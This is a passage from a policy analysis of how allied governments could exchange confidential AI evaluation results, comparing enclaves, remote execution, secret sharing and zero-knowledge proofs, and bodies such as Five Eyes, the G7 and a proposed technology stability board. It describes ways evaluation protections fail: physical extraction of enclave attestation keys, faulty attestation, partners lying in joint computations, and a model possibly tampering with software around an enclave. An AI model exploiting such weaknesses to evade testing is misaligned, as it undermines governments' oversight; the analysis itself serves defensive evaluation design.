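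Members could instead keep their results in national databases that other members can query. A Canadian tester might ask which institutes have found that a new model can take over a hospital network. Each member's server would check what the tester is allowed to see and reply with a score, a file or a refusal. The member that holds the results can change the permissions at any time, but it can't recall what it has already sent. Each reply that leaves the country is still a transfer, so the legal rules still apply, but only to material that someone has requested.

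This design has two practical weaknesses. A country may not know what to search for, so the system would still need to send alerts automatically. A search of every store also requires every store to be working. If each of ten stores is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all ten will be available only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

Partners could read the most sensitive material under supervision on the owner's premises. The AI Act already has a similar arrangement for police, immigration or asylum authorities that develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves. The technical documents stay on the authorities' premises, and only regulators' staff with the right security clearance may read them. However, the regulators can obtain a copy on request, which an institute protecting a working attack would probably want to forbid.

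| Design | Speed | Legal exposure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central store | Minutes | Highest: every file is subject to the host's law | High, because the sender no longer holds the only copy |
| National stores that answer queries | Minutes if replies are automatic, a day or more if a person approves them | Each reply must meet the sender's rules | Limited to what the owner sends |
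| Supervised reading | Days or weeks, allowing for clearance and travel | No file leaves, but export and secrecy rules may still apply to the visitor | Lowest, though visitors remember what they read |

A mixture of central storage, local storage and on-site access seems best. In the invented hospital test, the institute would send its short warning to a central store that copies it to every member. It would keep the scores and settings in its own store, which would release them automatically to a small trusted group. Partners who wanted the transcripts would have to visit the institute. Running three systems costs more than running one, and small institutes might reasonably ask richer members to pay for theirs.

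Supervised reading works for checking whether a model really broke in or found a file with the answer. It is much less useful for comparing thousands of transcripts from several countries, because a visitor can be in only one country's reading room at a time. To compare them without pooling the files, members would need cryptographic tools.

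## Joint analysis without moving the data

Partners can often compare transcripts held in several countries without cryptography, by sending the same question to each country and collecting the answers. They need stronger methods when the question itself is secret, or when they don't trust whoever would run it. Some of these methods slow a language model by only a few percent, while others would take centuries to run one long attempt at a cyber range.

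| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom members must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | A partner's program, sent to where the data is | Output that the data's owner approves | The owner, to run the program on the right data |
| Secure enclave | An encrypted model, test and code from different parties | Results, for whichever parties they agreed on | The chip maker, and anyone who can touch the machine |
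| Secure multi-party computation | Random-looking pieces of each member's data | One agreed figure | Enough members not to collude, and each to enter true data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Data that only the prover sees | Proof that a statement about the data is true | Whoever vouches that the data is genuine |

### Sending the question to the data

In remote execution, a partner writes a program, and the owner of the data reads it, runs it on its own computers and returns only the output it approves. In the invented hospital test, a Canadian evaluator might suspect that the model had found a file with the answer instead of breaking in. The evaluator could send a short script to count how many of the nine successful transcripts show the model opening such a file, and the institute might reply "0 of 9". The same script could go to all ten members if they keep their logs in the same format.

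Dailymotion, a French video platform, tried this kind of analysis in 2023 with the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the trial, which used tools from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the open-source software PySyft. Dailymotion put its records on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data to write their code against. The researchers explained what they wanted to know, and the company reviewed their code and ran it on the real records. The researchers found that Dailymotion's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the real records, neither side needed a long legal review.

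Running the programs takes little computing, but somebody has to read each one. A hurried reviewer might approve a script that hides whole records in the decimal places of an "average". The data owner can also refuse an awkward question or run the script on a tidied copy of the data. Remote execution is therefore good for finding honest mistakes but not for catching a dishonest partner. It also reveals the question to the data owner, so an institute that sends its private test tasks to a developer this way discloses them.

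### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the company running the machine can't read what is inside. A developer can send in a model and an institute can send in a test. This does move the data, but only into the enclave, where neither can see the other's material.

The institute first needs to know that a machine in a distant data centre really is an enclave and is running the agreed software. The check is called remote attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

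1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control.
3. The institute sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the fingerprints. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.
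4. The institute compares the fingerprints with those of the agreed software, which it can rebuild from public source code. If they all match, it sends its test, encrypted so that only that enclave can read it.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless, so both parties have to read the code first. That is awkward when the code contains trade secrets. PySyft's developers offer a compromise in which a company blacks out part of its code, and a tool checks that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

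*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports a trial that OpenMined ran with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. The trial used public substitutes for the secret material: GPT-2, an old model, for Anthropic's own, and five rows from a biology dataset for AISI's questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of both, the two organisations approved the code, and the enclave ran it and then shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The transfer and the run took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

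In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will use PySyft, and their findings will inform voluntary standards. CAISI has not published results from the agreement, and the announcement doesn't mention sharing with other governments.

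The first trials with real secrets on both sides took place that summer. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already on sale, into an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested it with prompts from a reserve kept by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. No model had processed the prompts before, and they covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

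The Singaporean test is the most relevant to an exchange because a government institute tested a foreign company's closed model without handing over its questions. But Trask and colleagues published no scores, so other governments can learn about the method from the trials, but not about the model.

The protection was also weaker than the design allows. An enclave normally protects the user only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Google's code was proprietary and outsiders couldn't inspect it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild part of the operating software to check its fingerprint. The arrangement probably protected well against test questions accidentally ending up in Google's training data. To guard against a developer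 determined to read the questions, an exchange would want a different company to run the cloud and an independent body to check the attestation.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in their announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that the method avoids compromising "data sovereignty or security". That claim is too strong for government data. Encrypted prompts still travel to wherever the enclave is, which may count as a transfer abroad, and the companies that make the chips, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, are all American.

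### What enclaves cost and how they fail

Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the loss of computing speed, but did not measure it themselves. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured the loss in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, using the same type of Google machine and two open models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. With the protection switched off, the machine produced 18% more text with the smaller model and 21% more with the larger one. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a smaller penalty of 4–8% on the same kind of chip.

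Configuration seems to explain much of the spread. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested newer chips, up to eight at a time, with models of up to 397 billion parameters. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed, while those running standard software lost 30–40%. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between chips, since the calculations ran at almost full speed. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but they compared each system with and without protection on the same machine, which is the right design. They did not test whether the protection works.

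For most evaluations these costs are small. If the median $168 run on AISI's Zero Energy range became 21% more expensive, it would cost about $203. Older enclaves that work only on ordinary processors are much more expensive. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), processing the same amount of text cost $5.80 in such an enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The researchers also had to compress the model because the enclave had limited memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, so an ally would need to know which version produced a score.

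In their design, the enclave signs a record that links the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions to the final score, and publishes it in a public log. An exchange could do the same. An ally who later receives a score of 51.4% could then check that it came from that model and that test, but couldn't tell from the log whether the test was any good.

Enclaves have failed in two ways that matter to governments. The first is through physical access to the server. In the attack described on Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page, researchers attached a device to a server's memory connection. SC Media reports that they used cheap electronics to extract the keys that Intel and AMD chips use to prove they are genuine, and that neither company intends to issue a fix. Someone with those keys could make an unprotected machine pass attestation. Enclaves therefore protect poorly against a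 host that controls the building, and a hostile intelligence service could easily afford the equipment.

Faulty software is the other danger. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave service that WhatsApp built for AI features and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after it had taken its fingerprint. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. Meta had far more engineers available for this work than a small institute has.

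Members could run the same test on enclaves from two manufacturers, so a forger would have to break both. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, because breaking either enclave exposes the model and the questions. The second run makes sense when members worry more about a false result than about a leak.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation lets members calculate a joint result without a trusted machine. The simplest version is secret sharing, in which each member splits its number into random pieces.

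Suppose three institutes want to know how many attempted break-ins they suffered last week, in case somebody is attacking the whole exchange. None wants to admit its own count. The true counts are 12, 7 and 20. They work "modulo 100", which means keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each institute picks two pieces at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count:

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum | Last two digits |
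|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 45 | 80 | 87 | 212 | 12 |
| B's count | 33 | 61 | 13 | 107 | 7 |
| C's count | 90 | 5 | 25 | 120 | 20 |
| Column total | 168 → 68 | 146 → 46 | 125 → 25 | | |

Each institute keeps one piece and sends the other two to its partners. It then adds the pieces in its own column and announces the last two digits of the sum. The announced totals, 68, 46 and 25, add up to 139. The last two digits, 39, are the true total (12 + 7 + 20).

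A single piece reveals nothing about the count. A receives 33 from B, but B's count could still be anything from 0 to 99. If it is 7, B's other two pieces add up to 74. If it is 50, they add up to 17. Because B chose the pieces at random, the 33 gives A no reason to favor either count. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, or a week with 139 break-ins would also come out as 39.

Now suppose A and B compare notes. They know their own counts, 12 and 7, so they subtract them from the total:

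39 − 12 − 7 = 20

That is C's count. Better encryption wouldn't help, because the agreed answer itself reveals it. With ten members, nine would have to pool their counts to expose the tenth, so larger groups are safer. Repeated questions can also expose a member's count. If the total is 39 on Monday and 46 on Tuesday after one more institute joins, and nothing else has changed, the newcomer's count is 7. Members can set a minimum group size and limit how often they ask. They can also add a little random noise to the total, though with counts this small the noise could easily hide a real attack.

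The method is also vulnerable to lying. C could enter 0 instead of 20 and nobody would know. C could also announce 35 instead of 25 for its column, so that the others calculate 49 while only C knows that the answer is 39. Some protocols catch the second trick, though they take more work to run, but none can verify that a member's original number was true.

Addition is fast because each institute can do its part alone, but multiplication requires the members to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports one of the faster systems, in which two servers run BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model. One pass over 128 tokens took about 3 seconds, moved 2.4 gigabytes of data and used up 37 gigabytes of keys prepared beforehand. Adding members increases the delay. In *Federated Inference* (2026), it rose from under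 a second with two parties to several seconds with five, excluding network delay.

For now, the method is too slow to use on larger models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a speed of about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a slowdown of less than 7% in an enclave. At that speed, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview for one network attack would take about 950 years, even with a model far smaller than Mythos.

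Beers and Toner report that OpenMined is helping the statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy to analyse their data jointly without exposing it. (Their centre at Georgetown University was an early funder of PySyft.) Bogdanov, writing in 2023 for Cybernetica, an Estonian company that develops such tools, proposed two pilots for allies. One was the threat-sharing network, which he hoped would eventually cover all of NATO. The other would combine European and American health statistics, starting with totals for large populations because those carry little risk to any individual. His study contains no trial or measurements. Starting with low-risk totals still seems right for an AI exchange, since members could learn the procedure before a mistake could hurt anyone.

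### Proving something about a test

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might publish a fingerprint of its model and prove that this exact model produced particular answers, while keeping the weights secret. An ally could check the proof without trusting a chip maker or visiting a laboratory.

Proofs take much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. One run took 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check, and the proof file was about the size of a small digital photo. At that rate, proving the results of a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about four and a half days on one machine. According to *DiFR* (2025), a more general tool needs about 44 minutes for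 each token from a model of the same size.

Researchers are trying two ways around this. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of a model, so that many machines can work at once. Each proof is only about 7 kilobytes, but the reported sizes are for models far narrower than today's. *Towards Verifiable AI* instead checks a random sample of the calculation. The developer commits to every step in advance, then reveals the few that the checker picks. The commitment took 6 milliseconds and the check took 12. But each check discloses some of the model's weights, so the method gives up part of the secrecy that zero-knowledge proofs are meant to provide.

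Besides being slow, a proof requires whoever makes it to hold both the model and the questions, so a developer proving its own score would see the institute's private test. The proof can't show that the fingerprint belongs to the model the company will release. It also can't show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, so a developer could honestly prove a low score on a weak test.

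Proving smaller statements is practical now. AISI could publish a fingerprint of its list of results and later prove that the number of successes on the list was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the exact score. Allies would still have to trust that AISI recorded the results correctly.

### What an exchange could use now

An urgent alert doesn't need these methods, because it is short and the sender wants people to read it. The methods are useful later, when allies want to check a finding or learn more from it.

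Remote execution is ready and is the best place to start. Members could approve a set of standard scripts in advance, for instance to search transcripts for leaked solutions or to recalculate a score with unfinished runs counted as failures. An ally could then check a result on the night it arrived. Without advance approval, reviewing the scripts would probably take longer than the rest of the process. *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, likewise cites the 2024 trial to argue that legal agreements and code review now delay enclave tests more than computing speed does.

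Enclaves could help most with the independent second test, which few institutes can run because few can get an unreleased model. Japan could send private questions to an enclave holding a model that Japan will never possess. This is feasible today for sets of questions and for models that fit on one machine. The largest models need many machines, and nobody has yet shown a double-blind test at that scale. Running a cyber range inside an enclave is harder still, because an agent needs tools, a network and many hours, while an enclave is safest when almost nothing can leave it. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop at once if a model tampered with the software around it, because the fingerprint would no longer match. That seems optimistic, since the chip fingerprints the software as it loads and wouldn't necessarily detect a later change.

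Even when the enclave works perfectly, the model's answers can carry dangerous information out of it. If a tester asks about biological weapons and the model helps, that text leaves the enclave with the results. A program inside the enclave could grade the answers and release only the score, but automatic graders make mistakes, and nobody would be able to find those mistakes by reading the answers.

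Participation is also still voluntary with an enclave. Using one weakens the argument that foreign testing means sending a model abroad, and this might have helped AISI in September 2026. But the developer still has to load the model and approve the test, and a company that has agreed to a White House request to wait can decline to do either.

Secret sharing suits simple totals, such as the number of attempted break-ins or the number of institutes that have found a way round a particular safeguard. Members should agree beforehand on what they are counting. If Singapore leaves out unfinished runs and South Korea counts them as failures, a secure total will mix the two, and nobody will be able to spot this by checking the inputs. Testers found the fault behind Singapore's low maths score in 2024 by reading one another's code and logs, which these methods prevent. It would be sensible to run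 each new joint analysis on public models and open data first, and to hide the inputs only once the figures agree.

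## Which body could run the exchange

Whoever runs the exchange has to keep the contact list, approve the standard scripts, check members' security and phone any government that hasn't opened its alert. Several existing allied groups could do this. Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, has the best secure channels but only five members. The Network has the most testing skill, though it has no publicly known arrangement for handling secrets.

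| Candidate | Members | Legal authority | Handling secrets | Technical skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | Two | None over developers | Good where the pair already shares classified material | Depends on the two institutes | Fast if both want it |
| Five Eyes | Five | None over developers | Strongest | Strong on cyberattacks, less so on AI testing | Fast between agencies, slow to reach hospitals |
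| The Network | Ten | None, apart from the EU's power over its own market | No public arrangements | Strongest | Joint exercises take months |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | None | None of its own | Borrowed from members and the OECD | One leaders' summit a year |
| Technology stability board (proposed) | Undecided | Probably none | Not designed | Not hired | Unknown |

### Two governments at a time

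Britain and Canada have probably come closest to the proposed exchange in a public agreement. They renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will improve how they share information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", and hold regular exchanges on what advanced models can do and how to test them. They will also work on interoperable security standards, which should make it easier for one country to recognise another's practices.

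The commitments get weaker as they get closer to actual testing. The two governments have committed only to exploring coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. They set no deadline for passing on a finding and published no list of what counts as sensitive. Canada would probably receive more than it sends, because AISI is the partner that regularly tests unreleased models.

Two governments can agree within weeks, and nobody else can delay them. If Canada later signed the same terms with Japan, and Japan signed them with France, a larger group could form from these matching two-country agreements.

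A close relationship guarantees little, though. On 23 September, Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was building an AI defence partnership with the United States. The next day, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

### Five Eyes

Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 British–American agreement on intercepted communications. Its agencies already have secure networks, security-cleared staff and settled rules for passing material on. They also give public advice, and in June 2026 the five countries' cybersecurity partnership urged organisations to act on the growing risk of AI-assisted attacks.

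Washington's division of the work makes Five Eyes even more useful. Under Trump's June order, the NSA, which is the main American agency in Five Eyes, decides which models pass the classified hacking threshold. CAISI represents the United States in the Network, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. It is also unclear whether the government's early access to models will feed into CAISI's tests. The most sensitive American findings may therefore be held by the NSA, which routinely shares secrets with London and Ottawa, and may never reach the officials who attend Network meetings.

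Five Eyes would still be a poor choice to run the whole exchange. It leaves out France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU, all of which have government testers. Once a finding enters an intelligence system, it is also hard to release to people without security clearance, such as the person who installs a hospital's software updates. Some developers may be less willing to hand over a model if they expect spy agencies to read the results.

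Political disputes can also reduce what allies share through these channels. In the 1980s the United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand after the country turned away ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

### The Network and the G7

The Network's members have found one another's scoring errors and written common guidance, which no other group on the list has done. But turning the Network into an alert service would change its character. Its members can argue openly about prompts and graders partly because little of what they discuss is secret. A channel for unreleased models would need inspections and a way to suspend members, and the Network's founding text provides for neither.

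In Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers promised to "initiate discussions" that would include Network members and the OECD, with the aim of making different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to understand and compare (G7, 2026). They also praised a revised version of the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which companies describe how they manage AI risks. Neither step involves governments sending each other test results.

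At Evian less than three weeks later, the leaders discussed sharing information about incidents. But the texts they published didn't mention the Hiroshima process, according to Tanner and colleagues. The G7 has no permanent staff, and each year's host sets the agenda. The United States will host in 2027. In September, as 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI, the Trump administration was rejecting any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The administration might still be interested in a voluntary exchange of warnings, since that isn't regulation, but other members can't count on it.

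The best argument for the G7 is the contact network it set up in 1997, when it was becoming the G8. Each of the eight countries named a contact point to take urgent computer-crime requests at any hour, and dozens of other countries later joined. The network needs no headquarters because each member staffs its own contact point. An AI exchange could copy this design for short warnings, but it would need something more secure for scores and transcripts.

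### Two declarations in the autumn

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. Its first signatories were the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

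By late October, 29 countries had signed. But Bello (2026) argues in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that governments can't respond together when a model crosses a threshold unless they have agreed on the threshold and can detect the crossing. An exchange of test results would help with detection, so it probably has to come before the institution.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by Macron. The signatories committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, and described rapid alerts as essential. But on building a channel, they committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

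They also promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. That would make results easier to compare, but an institute can't use a public repository to share a finding that has to stay secret for another three weeks.

The alerts might cover a finding that an unreleased model took over a simulated hospital network in a test. The signatories want to share information on serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", and governments could read that phrase to include such a result.

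Counts of the signatories differ because the declaration stayed open for signature. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups on the first day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the total to nine governments, but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

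The parties that didn't sign the Paris Call matter more than those that did. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, did sign the declaration and so promised to share alerts, although their own government stayed out of it. In principle they could warn the Canadian or French government directly. But in June and September the White House showed that it could order or ask the same companies to hold back their models, and it could presumably make them withhold warnings or ask them to.

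The table shows where the Network's ten members stand. It uses the launch list for the Call for Control, since other governments signed later.

| Network member | Five Eyes | G7 | Call for Control at launch | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU | No | Takes part | Yes (Commission) | No |
| France | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | No | Yes |
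| Kenya | No | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Canada is the only government with a yes in every column, which makes it a natural go-between, and it is also the government asking for a new body.

### Canada's technology stability board

In September 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the world could use a "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

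The G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 after the financial crisis. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, looks for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates standards and publishes reviews of whether members follow them. But it can't pass a law, fine a bank or force a member to adopt a standard, and its charter creates no legal obligations. A member that falls behind faces embarrassment and pressure from the others. The FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) reports that progress on a G20 plan to improve international payments still depends on what national authorities and companies do.

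This kind of pressure would probably work less well in AI. Many of the officials who meet at the FSB can order banks in their own countries to hold more capital. AISI and CAISI can't order a developer to do anything, so a board of such institutes could agree on a rule that none of them had the power to apply. The EU AI Office is the main exception.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a more hands-on body than the FSB, which leaves inspecting individual banks to national supervisors. On 22 September he discussed it with G7 counterparts and said it would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). A board that tested models itself would need engineers, secure computers and permission from developers, and the existing institutes already struggle to get all three. A board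 that only coordinated national tests would be cheaper and quicker to set up.

Another arrangement from finance fits the problem better. Under standards the FSB issued in 2011, regulators form a crisis management group for each of the largest international banks. The group includes regulators from the bank's home country and from the foreign countries where the bank matters most, and its members agree on how to share confidential information about the bank. An AI version might have a small group for each leading developer. American agencies would be the home authority for OpenAI, and Britain, Japan and the EU could be among the foreign members. The wider board would write the rules but would not see the evaluation results.

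The proposal had made little progress by December, when Canada still seemed to be advocating for it. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026). Ten weeks earlier, he had said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", as quoted in *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026). No charter, budget, headquarters or list of members appears to be public.

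The next big opportunity is the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Trump rejects Britain's push for global AI rules, so a board would have a better chance if its founders presented it as a way to share warnings.

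### Small club or wide membership

A small club can share more because each extra holder of a secret raises the risk of a leak. It can also be faster, but mainly when members have to approve each message, because software delivers an alert to 50 governments about as quickly as to three.

Suppose every member must agree before an alert goes out, and each one's duty officer answers within an hour 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them answer within the hour is:

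- 73% for three members (0.9³)
- 35% for ten members (0.9¹⁰)
- 5% for 29 members (0.9²⁹)

If the sender decides alone, the size of the group hardly matters. An exchange meant to have many members should therefore avoid decisions by consensus, at least for urgent warnings.

The first argument for a wide body is that the existing groups cover few countries. The Network reaches 35 of the UN's 193 members if all 27 EU countries count, and Five Eyes reaches five. Hospitals in the other countries use much of the same software. Criminals who break into a hospital's network can also use its computers to attack others, so allies benefit when outsiders install updates early.

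A body with many member countries is also harder to dismiss as a bloc. If the Five Eyes announced that a Chinese model was dangerous, Beijing would call the finding political, and many other governments might agree. A matching result from Singapore or Kenya would be more persuasive, provided their testers had run the tests themselves.

China is the hardest case, because a body without it would leave out the second-largest AI power. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a UN scientific panel's report that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that British leadership through the G20 needs the support of both the United States and China. China is a member of the FSB, so a board with the same membership would include it. Canada may have a narrower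 group in mind. Solomon reportedly spoke with other G20 countries about the idea on 18 September, and the Cabinet Office describes a meeting he convened that day as one of "like-minded ministers".

No American agency will send China a transcript of a successful attack by an unreleased American model, and it would be foolish to design an exchange that depends on it. China could still receive warnings that are about to become public. It could also join a separate channel for incidents involving open-weight models, which neither government can recall once people have downloaded them. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July dialogue named this as one of the few subjects on which the two countries might cooperate.

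Excluding China entirely has a drawback, because China is building a rival organisation. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The signatories included no Western countries and few African ones, and some participants in the dialogue dismissed it as being for show. But a Chinese government institute has also invited organisations everywhere to pool their AI evaluation resources, and a country that gets nothing from the allied exchange has good reason to accept. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for chips and AI and had 24 signatories by the end of June. Some participants feared that the two initiatives would deepen the division into blocs.

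Countries without testing institutes may want more than warnings. In consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that, according to the Finnish government, the main message of the 23 November summit in Barbados included sharing the benefits of AI more evenly. An exchange that offered these countries training, or a way to run their own questions on a protected model, would be more attractive than one that only sent warnings.

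Free-riding, meaning taking results without contributing any, is less of a problem for warnings than for the testing behind them. A warning takes almost no effort to copy, and Kenya's use of it doesn't make it less useful to Britain. The main danger is that governments that can afford their own testers will rely on AISI instead. The exchange would then have fewer independent checks, and British taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for other countries' testing.

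*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a more ambitious scheme, in which an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear power would grow out of allies' cooperation in the Network. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced AI chips, which would give them a strong incentive to comply. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. Threatening to withhold chips would be far too severe for an exchange of warnings, and the threat would depend largely on the United States, the member most able to cut off the others' access. Asking for contributions in kind seems fairer. Kenya could test safeguards in Swahili, and Japan could pay for an independent second test.

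### A small group inside a wider one

In a layered exchange, a core group would share sensitive results and a much wider set of governments would receive warnings, so a single membership would not have to serve both purposes. The arrangement below is an example.

| Layer | Who belongs | What they receive | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core group | Governments that can protect the material and repeat or review a test | Scores, settings and the developer's name within hours | Their own results, second tests and access for inspectors |
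| The Network | Its existing members | The finding without the developer's name, at the same time | Tests in local languages and work on common methods |
| Warning list | Any government with a contact point staffed day and night | A plain warning, on launch day at the latest | A report on what their defenders did |

In the hypothetical hospital test, governments on the warning list would learn by launch day that hospitals should install updates earlier than planned. China could be on that list, because excluding it would protect almost nothing by then.

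Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom could start the core group. All four belong to the G7 and the Network and signed the Paris Call, so they wouldn't need to wait for an American signature. The United Kingdom and Canada could still send classified findings through Five Eyes, but they would have to write a second version for France and Japan.

This group would depend heavily on Britain, because AISI is the only one of the four institutes known to test unreleased American models regularly. AISI could lose that access again. American membership would add many more results but would not remove that risk. The EU would be a valuable early addition because it has the legal power to demand access.

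One problem with layers is that core members may send the wider group warnings so vague that hospitals learn to ignore them. Hospitals already hear "install your updates" every month. A useful warning would specify the kind of network at risk and roughly when attackers might get the model, even if it didn't name the company.

Countries may also resent being outside the core. Published entry rules would help, as they would for the American trusted partners scheme. The core could report each year how many restricted findings it shared, how many led to a wider warning, and how long each warning took.

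A technology stability board could check those figures. The FSB is good at reviewing whether members follow agreed rules, and the technology board could do the same without holding any unreleased models. The core group could begin before the board exists by sharing a telephone list and sending a few practice alerts about fictional models.
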